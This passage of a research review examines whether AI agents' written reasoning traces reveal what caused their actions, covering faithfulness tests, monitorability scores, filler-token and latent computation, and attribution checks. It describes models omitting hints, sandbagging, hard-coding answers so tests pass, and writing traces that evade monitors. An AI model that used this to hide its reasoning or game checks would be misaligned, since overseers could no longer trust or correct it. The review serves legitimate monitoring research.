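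Replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the tests, and in up to 60% with one model. When models were made to unlearn single steps, at least half of the testable traces from one model contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. These results show that the reasoning often affected the answer, but a misleading argument can affect it too. The unlearning test also counts a whole trace as faithful if any one of its steps passes, so longer traces have more chances to pass.

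To separate incomplete traces from unfaithful ones, the researchers generated 128 answers per question, kept only those that followed the hint, and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% at *k* = 16 for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern, the chance barely rose.

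Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as a sign of incompleteness. But the chance of at least one mention rises with *k* whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of naming the hint, 16 traces would give about an 89% chance of at least one mention. A monitor has only the trace from the actual run, which in this example would omit the hint 87% of the time. The extra samples could still help an investigation, because a single mention gives the investigator a cue to test.

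The reply's strongest experiment separates the hint's direct effect from the effect that passes through the trace. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = *p*(hint in prompt, original trace) − *p*(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, trace written with the hint) − *p*(no hint, original trace)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect, through the trace, was above zero for every small model and question set, and often about as large as the direct effect. Metadata hints, which state the answer, acted mostly directly, while visual patterns acted mostly through the trace. With the larger Qwen3-32B, traces written with a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

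So a trace can transmit the influence of a hint it never names, as the transplant experiment also showed. The trace could still be a rationalisation. Suppose a model settles on B as soon as it reads the hint, then produces an argument for B. If researchers paste that argument into a prompt without the hint, it may well lead the model to choose B, which would make the measured indirect effect positive.

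The judge model adds some uncertainty, because only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real and it detected only 31% of the real ones. If it flagged 20 mentions in 100 traces, about 7 would be correct and it would have missed about 16 others. The overall rate would be nearly right, with 20 mentions flagged and about 23 real, but about a fifth of the traces it labelled silent would name the hint. The researchers repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

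The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can be useful without matching the internal computation step by step, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. The cue tests show that an influence can't be ruled out just because the trace omits it. But the steps in a trace with such an omission may still affect the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava's reply establishes, so it makes sense to score them. Neither paper shows how to identify the causes of an action from the trace's text alone.

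### Measuring how well a monitor detects an influence

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) measures how well a second model, the monitor, can detect particular facts about an agent's behaviour from what the agent writes. It sets aside whether traces are faithful. The paper uses three kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What the researchers know | What the monitor looks for | Example |
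|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | How behaviour differs with and without a change to the input | Signs that the change influenced the agent | Case notes with or without the patient's own diagnosis |
| Process | Any correct solution must use one of a few known methods | One of those methods | A physics problem about a short-lived particle, with three accepted solutions |
| Outcome property | The result reveals what the agent did | Signs of that behaviour | An impossible coding task whose tests nevertheless pass, so the agent must have cheated |

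The score is the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of other cases that it leaves alone). Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Unlike accuracy, this score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare models.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because nobody knows which runs the intervention affected. In the coding example, the agent hard-codes the answer in 40% of runs with the remark about the lead engineer and 10% without it. If the remark never discourages a constant, the smallest share of the hard-coded runs that must be due to it is

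*R* = (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75

A monitor that flags at least 75% of the hard-coded runs scores 1 for true positives, and one that flags 60% scores 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. The final score is this number times the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the intervention. If those rates are 0.95 and 0.99, the monitor that flags 60% gets a final score of about 0.78.

The minimum can be too low, which inflates the monitor's score. In an example from the paper, a model follows a hint with probability 0.8 and otherwise guesses among four options. It gives the hinted answer 85% of the time, compared with 25% without the hint, so *R* is about 0.71. But the model followed the hint in 94% of the runs that gave this answer. In some of those runs, it would have guessed the same option anyway, so the hint produced the answer without being necessary for it. A monitor could miss about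 a quarter of the runs in which the model followed the hint and still receive a full score.

With GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, Guan and colleagues found most of the models they tested fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Models were generally easier to monitor when their traces were longer, and a monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and final answers. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it required more computation in total. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have been better at interpreting traces from other OpenAI models.

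The score also dropped sharply, as it should have, for a model that the researchers trained to write traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its traces shrank until some were single filler words such as "Weasel". Another model, trained not to discuss three specific topics, scored lower on only one of the 13 sets of tests, so a narrow set of tests could easily miss a problem of this kind. Two ordinary training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, caused no lasting decline.

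Later results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI cautions that the evidence that Astra could evade its monitors comes largely from tests in which it was told to try. It also says Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

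### Telling influence from noise

One of the declines in the original study was an artefact. Monitorability scores on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers badly, fell late in a training run, as if the model had learned to hide its sandbagging. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall to chance. By then the model had almost stopped sandbagging, but on some questions it still happened to give more wrong answers with the intervention than without it. The original method counted those differences as real effects and penalised the monitor for finding no sign of sandbagging in the traces.

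Keeping only questions with large measured effects would not solve this, because chance helps produce the largest measurements. The researchers' correction, released in April 2026, uses different samples to select a question and to score it:

1. Run the agent 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and put 60% of each set of runs in one group and the rest in another.
2. Keep the question only if the effect in the larger group exceeds 1.96 times its standard error.
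3. Calculate the monitor's score from the other group, provided the effect there is also above zero.

An unusually high result in the larger group can no longer inflate the score, because the smaller group contains different runs. Requiring a positive effect in the smaller group as well still introduces a little selection. After the correction, too few sandbagging questions remained late in training to support any score, so the apparent decline disappeared.

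The correction makes the test less sensitive to weak influences. The larger group has 18 runs with the intervention and 18 without it. When the behaviour occurs in about half of these runs, the effect must reach about 33 percentage points to pass. A hint that raises an answer's probability by 10 points, the minimum in the transplant experiment, would usually fail. The effects of 3 to 5 points in the hiring decisions would almost always fail, so a high score is little evidence that a monitor can detect biases of that size.

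### Predicting an action and explaining it

A monitor can predict an action without identifying its cause. In the coding run, the sentence "I will return 42 directly" reveals the edit whether the unclear code or the remark about the lead engineer led to it. Tests of outcome properties don't distinguish these cases, because they measure only whether the monitor can identify what the agent did.

The monitor may also fill gaps in the trace from its own knowledge. Guan and colleagues give the example of an agent that multiplies large numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow the working. They argue that this is why perfect monitoring doesn't require complete faithfulness. For the same reason, a successful prediction doesn't show that the trace contained everything that produced the action.

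Intervention tests come closer to measuring causes, because the researchers know how much the input changed the agent's behaviour. A monitor could still score well on them by flagging every run in which the trace mentions the intervention and the expected behaviour follows. To check for this, Guan and colleagues wrote examples in which both happened but the behaviour had another cause, and their monitor rarely flagged these examples.

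But the researchers tell the monitor which influence to look for, so the tests don't measure how well it would find one unprompted. Someone investigating a hard-coded 42 might never think of the remark about the lead engineer. Even if they did, rerunning the agent without it would show only that the remark accounted for at least 30 of the 40 hard-coded runs, not whether it accounted for the one under investigation.

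## Detecting computation that is never written down

An investigator who suspects that an agent relied on a cue its reasoning doesn't mention can remove the cue from the input and rerun the agent. Unwritten computation is harder to test because it happens in the model's activations, where there is no text to remove.

### Reasoning inside a forward pass

A model can do several steps of reasoning in one forward pass, because each layer works on the results of the layers before it. Suppose a model has to answer ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2 without writing any steps, where "mod" gives the remainder after division. It could work out 4 and 1 in its early layers, subtract them in a later layer and double the result before writing "6". The log would contain the question and the answer but not the intermediate results.

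The number of layers in a model limits how many steps can build on one another without being written down. Researchers call this limit the model's depth (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Korbak and colleagues pointed out that longer chains of steps have to pass through the written trace.

Meaningless text adds a different kind of capacity. A model computes activations for every token in its context, even a row of dots, and later tokens can use all of them. In a 40-layer model, 100 dots add 4,000 layer computations. The dots don't allow a longer chain of steps, because each step still has to happen in a higher layer than the one before. They should therefore help most with work that can be done in parallel, such as computing the partial products of a multiplication.

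### Why text-based attribution fails

Suppose a model has a 46% chance of giving a certain answer immediately and a 57% chance after 100 dots. The methods described so far would score the dots very differently:

- Deleting all the dots lowers the answer's log probability by 0.21, so the dots get credit although they contain no reason.
- Deleting one dot at a time has almost no effect, because 99 others remain.
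- Resampling from before and after the dots gives them an advantage of zero if the model writes the same dots in every rollout.

The last result applies to all hidden computation. Resampling can attribute the action only to steps that could have gone differently, such as the choice of a word or the result of a tool call. The text so far determines the computation inside a forward pass, so rollouts that start from the same text repeat that computation.

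If the agent in the coding run read the unclear code at O2 and edited the function without writing T3, deletion and resampling would both correctly attribute the edit to O2. But they could not show whether the agent judged the repair too difficult or decided that only the test mattered. A developer would need to know which, because tidying the file would help only in the first case.

### Filler text that improves answers

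*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) measures how much 13 leading models benefit from meaningless text. The three tasks, with 1,000 problems each, were multiplying four-digit numbers, solving arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code.

The researchers showed a model ten solved examples, each with the same filler between the question and the answer. They then gave the model a new question followed by the same filler and made it answer immediately. In the comparison runs, they left the filler out of both the examples and the new question. Because the filler was identical for every problem, it could not contain information about any answer.

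The paper reports gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table shows accuracy for seven of the models when the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic: no filler | Arithmetic: filler | Multiplication: no filler | Multiplication: filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
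| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

When accuracy is near one half, the difference between two runs of 1,000 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so the small gains and losses may be due to chance. The largest gains are well outside that margin. Counting variables was too easy for most of the models for filler to make a difference, so the results for that task come from Qwen3-235B.

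Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on arithmetic is unreliable. For the models in the table, the researchers prevented written reasoning by writing the beginning of each answer themselves. They could not do this for Opus 4.6, which wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of cases. They discarded those answers, which probably left the easier problems. For Opus 4.5, where they could use both procedures, accuracy was 67% when they discarded answers and 57% when they prevented written reasoning.

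The effect also depended on the type of filler. Almost every type helped Opus 4.5, but only some helped Qwen3-235B, and counting did not. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the fillers that had helped Qwen3-235B most tended to hurt it, and vice versa. A list of animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 91% to almost zero, because the model stopped giving short answers and wrote very long outputs. Deleting the names would greatly raise the probability of a correct answer, even though their effect had little to do with reasoning.

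Filler also helped Opus 4.5 meet a simple extra arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task.

### What happens during the filler

A model may do better after filler without using the filler to work on the problem. One way to check is to put the filler before the question. A model reads from left to right, so it can't work on a question while processing filler that comes before it. With the word "pause" repeated after the question, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. With the same text before the question, it gained 1.6 points on multiplication and lost 1.6 on arithmetic. This is consistent with the model working on the problem during the filler, but moving the filler also changes the distance between the question and the answer.

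Baherwani and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-235B as it counted variables. Animal names helped a lot on this task and Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) only a little. The researchers ran the model with Fibonacci filler, then replaced the activations at the filler with those from a run with animal names. They measured

recovery = (patched accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy) / (animal accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy)

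Patching all the filler positions at a single layer between 0 and 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference. Recovery dropped to 54% at layer 50 and was negative from layer 70 onward. Patching a single position recovered almost nothing, so a method that scores one token at a time would miss the effect.

Recovery was already 95% when the whole filler was patched at layer 0, but an activation there represents little more than its own word, so the patch is almost the same as typing the animal names. This result therefore does little to support the researchers' conclusion that the useful signal starts in the early layers. The fall in recovery after layer 40 is more informative, because it suggests that the later tokens had already received the relevant information from the filler by then.

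They also trained probes to predict the correct answer from the average activation across the filler. At layer 0, accuracy was 20%, which is chance. At layer 75, it was 70% with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% with no filler. All these figures are multiples of 1/150, so the test set probably had about 150 problems, which would put the margin of error on the 14-point gap between animal names and no filler at about 11 points. Accuracy was also highest with animal names at every other layer tested from layer 15 on, so the gap is unlikely to be random. Information about the answer therefore builds up during the filler, but the probe can't show that the model uses it.

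A further experiment weakens the case for hidden reasoning. On multiplication with no solved examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When the researchers blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The log probability of the correct answer rose by 0.63 with normal attention and by 0.64 with attention blocked. With attention blocked, the model could not have used the filler tokens to work on the problem. The filler may have helped by changing how the model spread its attention or where the answer came in the text.

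Even when filler clearly affects an answer, a deletion method's score does not show that any reasoning took place there, because the filler would get the same score either way.

### How much models can do without writing

The gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning, but some models can solve hard problems with no written working. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of new models. They find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

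One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working, based on the estimated time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model reached about 6 minutes.

The institute's first estimate for Astra, in September 2026, was about 30 minutes. The blog post *astra is hard to monitor* notes that the institute had little time for that test and warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, in which case the estimate partly measures memory. The post also argues that Astra's general ability would predict only 5 to 9 minutes, so something besides ordinary progress must have contributed.

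OpenAI's study of November 2026 looked for the causes of this ability. It found that models reason better without writing when their base model, the version that exists before any further training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better pretraining lowers perplexity, and the study found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, could make models better at following instructions about what their traces contain. OpenAI's researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

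The filler experiments are consistent with this link to pretraining. Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but neither method gave it an advantage that lasted after training ended.

These tests measure what a model can do when it isn't allowed to write out its reasoning, and a model that is free to write may still put its reasoning in the trace. Mathematics problems also contain everything needed to solve them, whereas a coding agent has to open a file to learn what it contains. Even a model with Astra's abilities therefore has to divide its work into readable commands and results, though between commands it could do a good deal of planning that the log doesn't show.

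### Comparing neutral answers with forced reasoning and forced silence

Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, try to detect such computation from the way a model behaves. Their Hidden CoT Detection Score needs a set of questions and a model whose activations the investigator can change. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask each question three times: once with a request for step-by-step reasoning, once with a request for only the answer, and once with a neutral prompt that mentions neither.
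2. Measure six features of each response. They are the time per token, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, the trend in that uncertainty, how often the answer survives a rewording of the question, how much accuracy falls when the prompt includes an irrelevant sentence about a barking dog, and how much it falls when the investigator switches off activations at apparently important steps.
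3. Remove the part of each feature that the length of the response predicts, and put all six on a common scale.
4. Calculate the distance *D* between the neutral response and each of the other two.

The score is

HCDS = *D*(neutral, answer only) − *D*(neutral, step by step)

If the neutral response is 3.2 units from the answer-only response and 1.8 from the step-by-step one, the score is 1.4. A positive score means the model behaves more as it does when it reasons step by step.

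The researchers tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to reason (Thinking) and one trained to follow instructions (Instruct). Thinking still reasoned when prompted not to, writing 575 tokens on average, so they inserted a sentence stating that it had finished thinking. They also inserted this sentence under the neutral prompt to keep the comparison fair. The table gives average scores on 50 questions of each kind.

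| Questions | Thinking, before length adjustment | Thinking, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (several steps) | 2.37 | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| One-step arithmetic | 1.17 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Looking up a fact | 1.90 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Without the adjustment for length, the score produces false positives. Thinking scored 1.17 on questions such as "What is 8 × 6?", which need no chain of reasoning. In an earlier design, where the neutral prompt lacked the inserted sentence, one-step arithmetic scored 2.15 and GSM8K only 1.02. Across two software set-ups, five of the eight results on easy questions were significantly positive before the adjustment and one was afterwards. That result, Instruct's 0.58 on arithmetic, did not recur in the second set-up.

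A more basic problem is that the neutral prompt lets the model reason openly. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Instruct's median response had 254 tokens under the neutral prompt, compared with 372 when asked for steps and 6 when asked for only an answer. On GSM8K, its responses to the neutral prompt were also closer in length to the step-by-step responses than to the answer-only ones. A positive score may therefore mean only that the model wrote out its reasoning without being asked, which an investigator could see by reading the response.

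The score can also miss hidden reasoning. It treats the answer-only response as an example of no reasoning, but the filler experiments and UK AISI's tests show that models can work through a problem and write only the answer. A neutral response produced this way would resemble the answer-only one and get a low score. Instruct solved 20% of the GSM8K problems when it gave only the answer, so some of those responses probably involved unwritten steps or memorised solutions.

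Singh and colleagues describe their result as consistent with hidden reasoning, not as proof of it. The score compares overall behaviour under different prompts, so it couldn't identify which part of an agent's run involved hidden computation.

### Replacing the trace

Investigators can also test for traces whose words don't contribute to the model's answer in the way they appear to. They replace a finished trace in several ways and have the model answer from each version.

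| Replacement | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The answer stays the same | The model didn't need the trace |
| Meaningless text of the same length | The answer changes when the trace is missing but returns with the meaningless text | The model needed the space or a signal to answer, not the words |
| A paraphrase | The answer changes | The exact wording carried information |

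Baherwani and colleagues found an example of the second pattern. They trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of school mathematics problems, with a trace for each problem, and rewarded it for solving the second problem while keeping that problem's working out of the first trace. The model solved 96.5% of the second problems with the first trace in place and 94.4% without it. Replacing the trace with a single random token restored the full accuracy, so the drop came from leaving that position empty, not from losing hidden working in the trace.

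An investigator who only deleted the trace would have reported a false positive. The opposite mistake is also possible, because filler can help a model compute. If meaningless text restores an answer, the investigator still has to find out whether the model used the text as a signal or as space for computation. Varying the text's length would help distinguish the two, since a signal should work equally well at any length.

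Paraphrases also produce false positives. Singh and colleagues checked 400 automatic rewordings of the questions used for their detection score. Six broke off mid-sentence, and some included part of the reasoning. In one question, a person had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them, and the rewording included the phrase "the remaining 3". If a reworded trace leads to a different answer, the investigator has to check that the rewording kept the meaning before concluding that the original contained a code.

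### Turning activations into text

A more direct approach is to translate activations into words and compare those words with the trace. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which takes activations from a middle layer and applies the calculation that the model normally uses on the last layer to choose a token. This gives a list of the words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

For the arithmetic problem above, an investigator could look for "4", "1" and "3" in the middle layers. If the numbers appear there in a sensible order but are missing from the trace, the model probably computed them without writing them down. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fang and Marks that used this kind of analysis to reconstruct the reasoning of a model trained to write in a cipher. The model's activations held the reasoning in a form close to ordinary language, even though the written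 text was encoded.

A translation will also include many details that do not affect the agent's action. After the coding agent reads the test and the file, its activations may represent a constant, a repair, the number 42 and the next word it is about to write. None of these has to appear in the trace, and the agent may use only some of them. Reporting every difference between the translation and the trace as hidden reasoning would produce many false positives. To test whether the agent used the constant, the investigator would have to change the activations that represent it and see whether the agent's edit changes.

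Arithmetic is a good first test of such a method because the researcher knows the correct intermediate values. But nobody knows which thoughts to expect before an agent takes a shortcut, so a fluent but wrong translation could go unnoticed.

### Models that reason outside text

All these detectors look for hidden computation in models that developers designed to reason in text. Other designs move some or all of the reasoning into activations on purpose. Baherwani and colleagues describe several:

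- Deng and others removed the steps of a model's written reasoning one by one during training. The model ended up solving more than half of the GSM8K problems with no visible reasoning.
- Hao and others fed the model's last internal state straight back in as its next input, without turning it into a word. This is called latent reasoning.
- Su and others mixed latent tokens, which have no meaning for a reader, with ordinary text.
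- Geiping and others had the model pass through some of its layers repeatedly before writing a token. Researchers call this looping or recurrent depth.

The designs differ in how long a chain of steps they allow. The table compares them for a model with 40 layers.

| Design | Longest chain of layers before the answer | What an observer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 40 | Nothing |
| 100 filler tokens | 40 | The filler |
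| Middle 20 layers run three times | 80 | Nothing |
| 100 latent steps | About 4,000 | Nothing |
| 100 tokens of written reasoning | About 4,000 | The reasoning |

Latent reasoning can be as deep as written reasoning, and each step can carry more information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most 17 bits, while an internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Developers also have commercial reasons to want models that reason this way. Baherwani and colleagues point out that hidden computation can make answers cheaper to produce, and that competitors can't train their own models on reasoning they never see.

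An agent built this way would still have to write its tool calls in a form that software can execute. Its log might therefore show the test result, the command to open the file, the code and the final edit, with a latent segment in place of each written thought. An investigator could still change a tool result and count the outcomes, or rerun the agent from points between its actions, but would have no sentences of reasoning to delete or score.

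Resampling within a latent segment would usually reveal nothing either. In a design like Hao's, each latent step is computed deterministically from the previous one, so the chance of a hard-coded answer is the same before and after the step. Every latent step therefore gets an advantage of zero, even if the agent worked out its whole plan during the segment. The credit goes instead to the tool results and the first words after the segment.

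### Recurrent depth in Astra

In September 2026, a report by The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth alarmed AI safety researchers. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, warned that scaling up the technique would give OpenAI the option to make traces impossible to monitor, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, feared that models would eventually do all or almost all of their reasoning in latent form.

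OpenAI disputed the report. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's statement that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that OpenAI did not intend this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said that the computations of current leading models, including Astra, are still less than twice as deep as GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. If that figure covers everything the model does between two written tokens, Astra's design is like the one in the third row of the table and far from the one in the fourth.

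The same article reports that Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, attributes Astra's shorter traces to greater capability rather than looping. He argues that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to backtrack less. He adds that within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar results, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer.

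Raschka's argument plausibly explains shorter traces, but not why Astra can solve a 40-minute problem without writing any working. A model that makes fewer written mistakes still has to do the calculation somewhere. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater capability rather than to its architecture. *astra is hard to monitor* finds the change too large for capability alone to explain, although it accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth. To settle the question, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, and compare what they can do without writing.

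### Reading activations instead

Activations are worth reading because unwritten computation has to take place there, whatever the trace contains. The probe on the animal names found information about the answer in text that would have been uninformative to a reader. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that activation-based monitors could detect computation that text-based monitors would miss. OpenAI's system card for Astra, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, lists activation monitoring among the alternatives the company is investigating.

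But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Baherwani and colleagues could train theirs because every problem had a known answer. To train one for the coding agent, an investigator would need many correctly labeled examples of agents that took a shortcut because the repair was hard, and many of agents that took one because they aimed only to pass the test. The investigator can't get those labels from the trace if the reasons given there are in doubt.

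Investigators also have to adapt the tools to each model. Different models benefited from different fillers, and a probe on one filler position found nothing, while a probe on the average of all positions succeeded. An investigator who doesn't know how a model spreads its computation over the text could easily look in the wrong place. Only the developer can use probes on a closed model.

Finding activations that cause an action is harder still. For one of the features in their score, Singh and colleagues estimated which steps in a response mattered most to the answer, then switched off the activations at those steps. They compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off activations at other steps in similar positions. In most cases the two losses were equal. Of the 70 cases where they differed, the chosen steps mattered more in 33 and less in 37, about what random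 choice would produce. They tested only one layer and describe this part of their method as preliminary.

For the coding agent that edits the function without writing a thought, an investigator with access to the model could run it on both the unclear file and a clear one. Copying activations from the second run into the first, known as activation patching, would show where the model represents the information that leads it to choose a constant. That would explain more than attributing the edit to O2 as a whole. But activation patching works best when the inputs differ in only one way, and the two files would differ in many.

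## How far an attribution can be trusted

Any attribution method will produce scores, but there are usually no known correct answers to check them against. Mahale and Shah could check theirs on artificial systems because they had built in the causes themselves. Nobody knows in advance why a real agent hard-coded 42, so researchers use indirect tests, and a wrong attribution can pass any of them.

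### Removing the top-ranked steps

To draw a perturbation curve, a researcher removes the highest-scoring step from a trace, then the two highest, then the three highest, and so on. After each removal, they measure how far the probability of the final action has fallen. A steep early fall suggests that the attribution method ranked the steps well. Wei and colleagues used this kind of test to evaluate AttriCoT.

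Such a test favours AttriCoT and other removal-based methods because it measures almost the same thing as they do. In the coding run, resampling the original agent ranks O2 first, but deleting O2 hardly changes the probability of the edit. The test's curve for the resampling ranking would therefore start almost flat, and a researcher might reject that ranking even though a developer could use it to find which file to tidy.

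A curve can also expose a weakness in methods that remove one step at a time, because it shows the effect of removing several steps together. T2 and T3 can each substitute for the other, so the probability drops sharply only when both are gone. Single deletions rank T2 last of the four steps, so a curve based on that ranking would not show the sharp drop until all four were gone. If the ranking started with T3 and T2, the drop would appear after two removals.

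### Comparing an explanation with random choices

Any deletion damages the text and can make the action less likely, so a fair test should compare the chosen passages with random ones of the same size. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, do this for explanations that pick out the important words in a text a model has to classify:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest and delete the rest.
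2. Measure how much of the model's original prediction survives.
3. Do the same for 50 random selections of the same size.
4. Report the win rate, which is the share of random selections that the explanation beats.
5. Repeat the test, but replace the other tokens with words from other examples instead of deleting them.

The measure in the second step is

retention = (score with the kept words − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

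In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and an empty review 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%. If that beats 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%. When replacement words fill the gaps, the score for the same explanation falls to 0.61 and the win rate to 68%.

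Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. These are some of the win rates for explanations based on attention.

| Model and task | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, logical relation between two sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, logical relation between two sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

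Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. Changing the type of edit moved 5 of 28 model-task combinations across that threshold. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts and lower ones on long reviews, perhaps because removing four fifths of a long review's words leaves it badly broken. They recommend reporting the results for both edits and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. The explanation for Qwen 2.5 in the table holds up under either edit.

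Under deletion, 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random. Nine of those had win rates between 45% and 50%, so these nine look uninformative rather than misleading, although Basu and Chakraborty warn that worse-than-random explanations actively mislead users.

The random comparison also changed the results for reasoning traces. ERASER, a benchmark from 2020, measures how much worse a model's output gets when the researcher removes the passages an explanation selected, but it has no random baseline. Basu and Chakraborty compared it with their own test on 10 models and six reasoning tasks. The two tests disagreed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those only ERASER gave a positive result. For Llama-70B on common-sense questions, the ERASER score was 0.95 out of 1, yet the selected passages beat only 19% of random ones.

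They also found no detectable correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as important. This weakens Qian and colleagues' comparison, which rated Drop plus Hold by its agreement with five human readers.

Doing better than random choice is a weak test of an attribution method on an agent's run. A method that always picked the last thought before the action would probably pass, because that thought usually states the action, but the method wouldn't show what led the agent to it.

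### Agreement between methods

Another way to check an attribution without an answer key is to apply several methods to the same trace. Agreement is most informative when the methods have different weaknesses. Two methods that each delete one step at a time will both overlook T2, so they would agree and both be wrong. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the methods may measure different things, as Mahale's two rules did.

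In Thought Anchors, resampling and receiver heads both favoured plans and doubts, but scores from blocking attention had an average correlation of only 0.20 with resampling scores. Sampling noise lowers such correlations. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations that each method would have with a repeat of itself, the highest correlation one can expect between the two methods is

√(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

Suppose two runs of resampling have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and blocking attention gives the same scores every time. The highest correlation to expect between the two methods is then 0.71, and an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to about 0.28 without noise. Noise may explain part of their disagreement, but with these figures the two methods would still mostly rank sentences differently.

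JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried the same techniques on legal reasoning in a five-day training project. Models read invented criminal cases with ambiguous evidence and returned a verdict of guilty or innocent. The sentences with the most influence under resampling mostly recalled facts of the case rather than expressing plans or doubts. The researchers suggest that a verdict depends more on gathering facts than on choosing a strategy.

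One project found very little overlap between the sentences that scored highest under different methods, and contrasted this with the "high correlations" in Thought Anchors. The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the 0.20 in Thought Anchors is not a high correlation, and the project's own correlation between attention and resampling importance was 0.23. The finding of little overlap is also based on a few examples, and the project did not calculate correlations between all the methods.

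The project also used different models for different techniques. It used mainly a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for resampling, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B for the deletion tests, receiver heads and forced verdicts. The same step can matter more in one model than in another, so the methods could have disagreed even if each was accurate for the model it was used on. The project therefore gives little evidence against the methods, but it suggests that the importance of planning sentences may be specific to mathematics.

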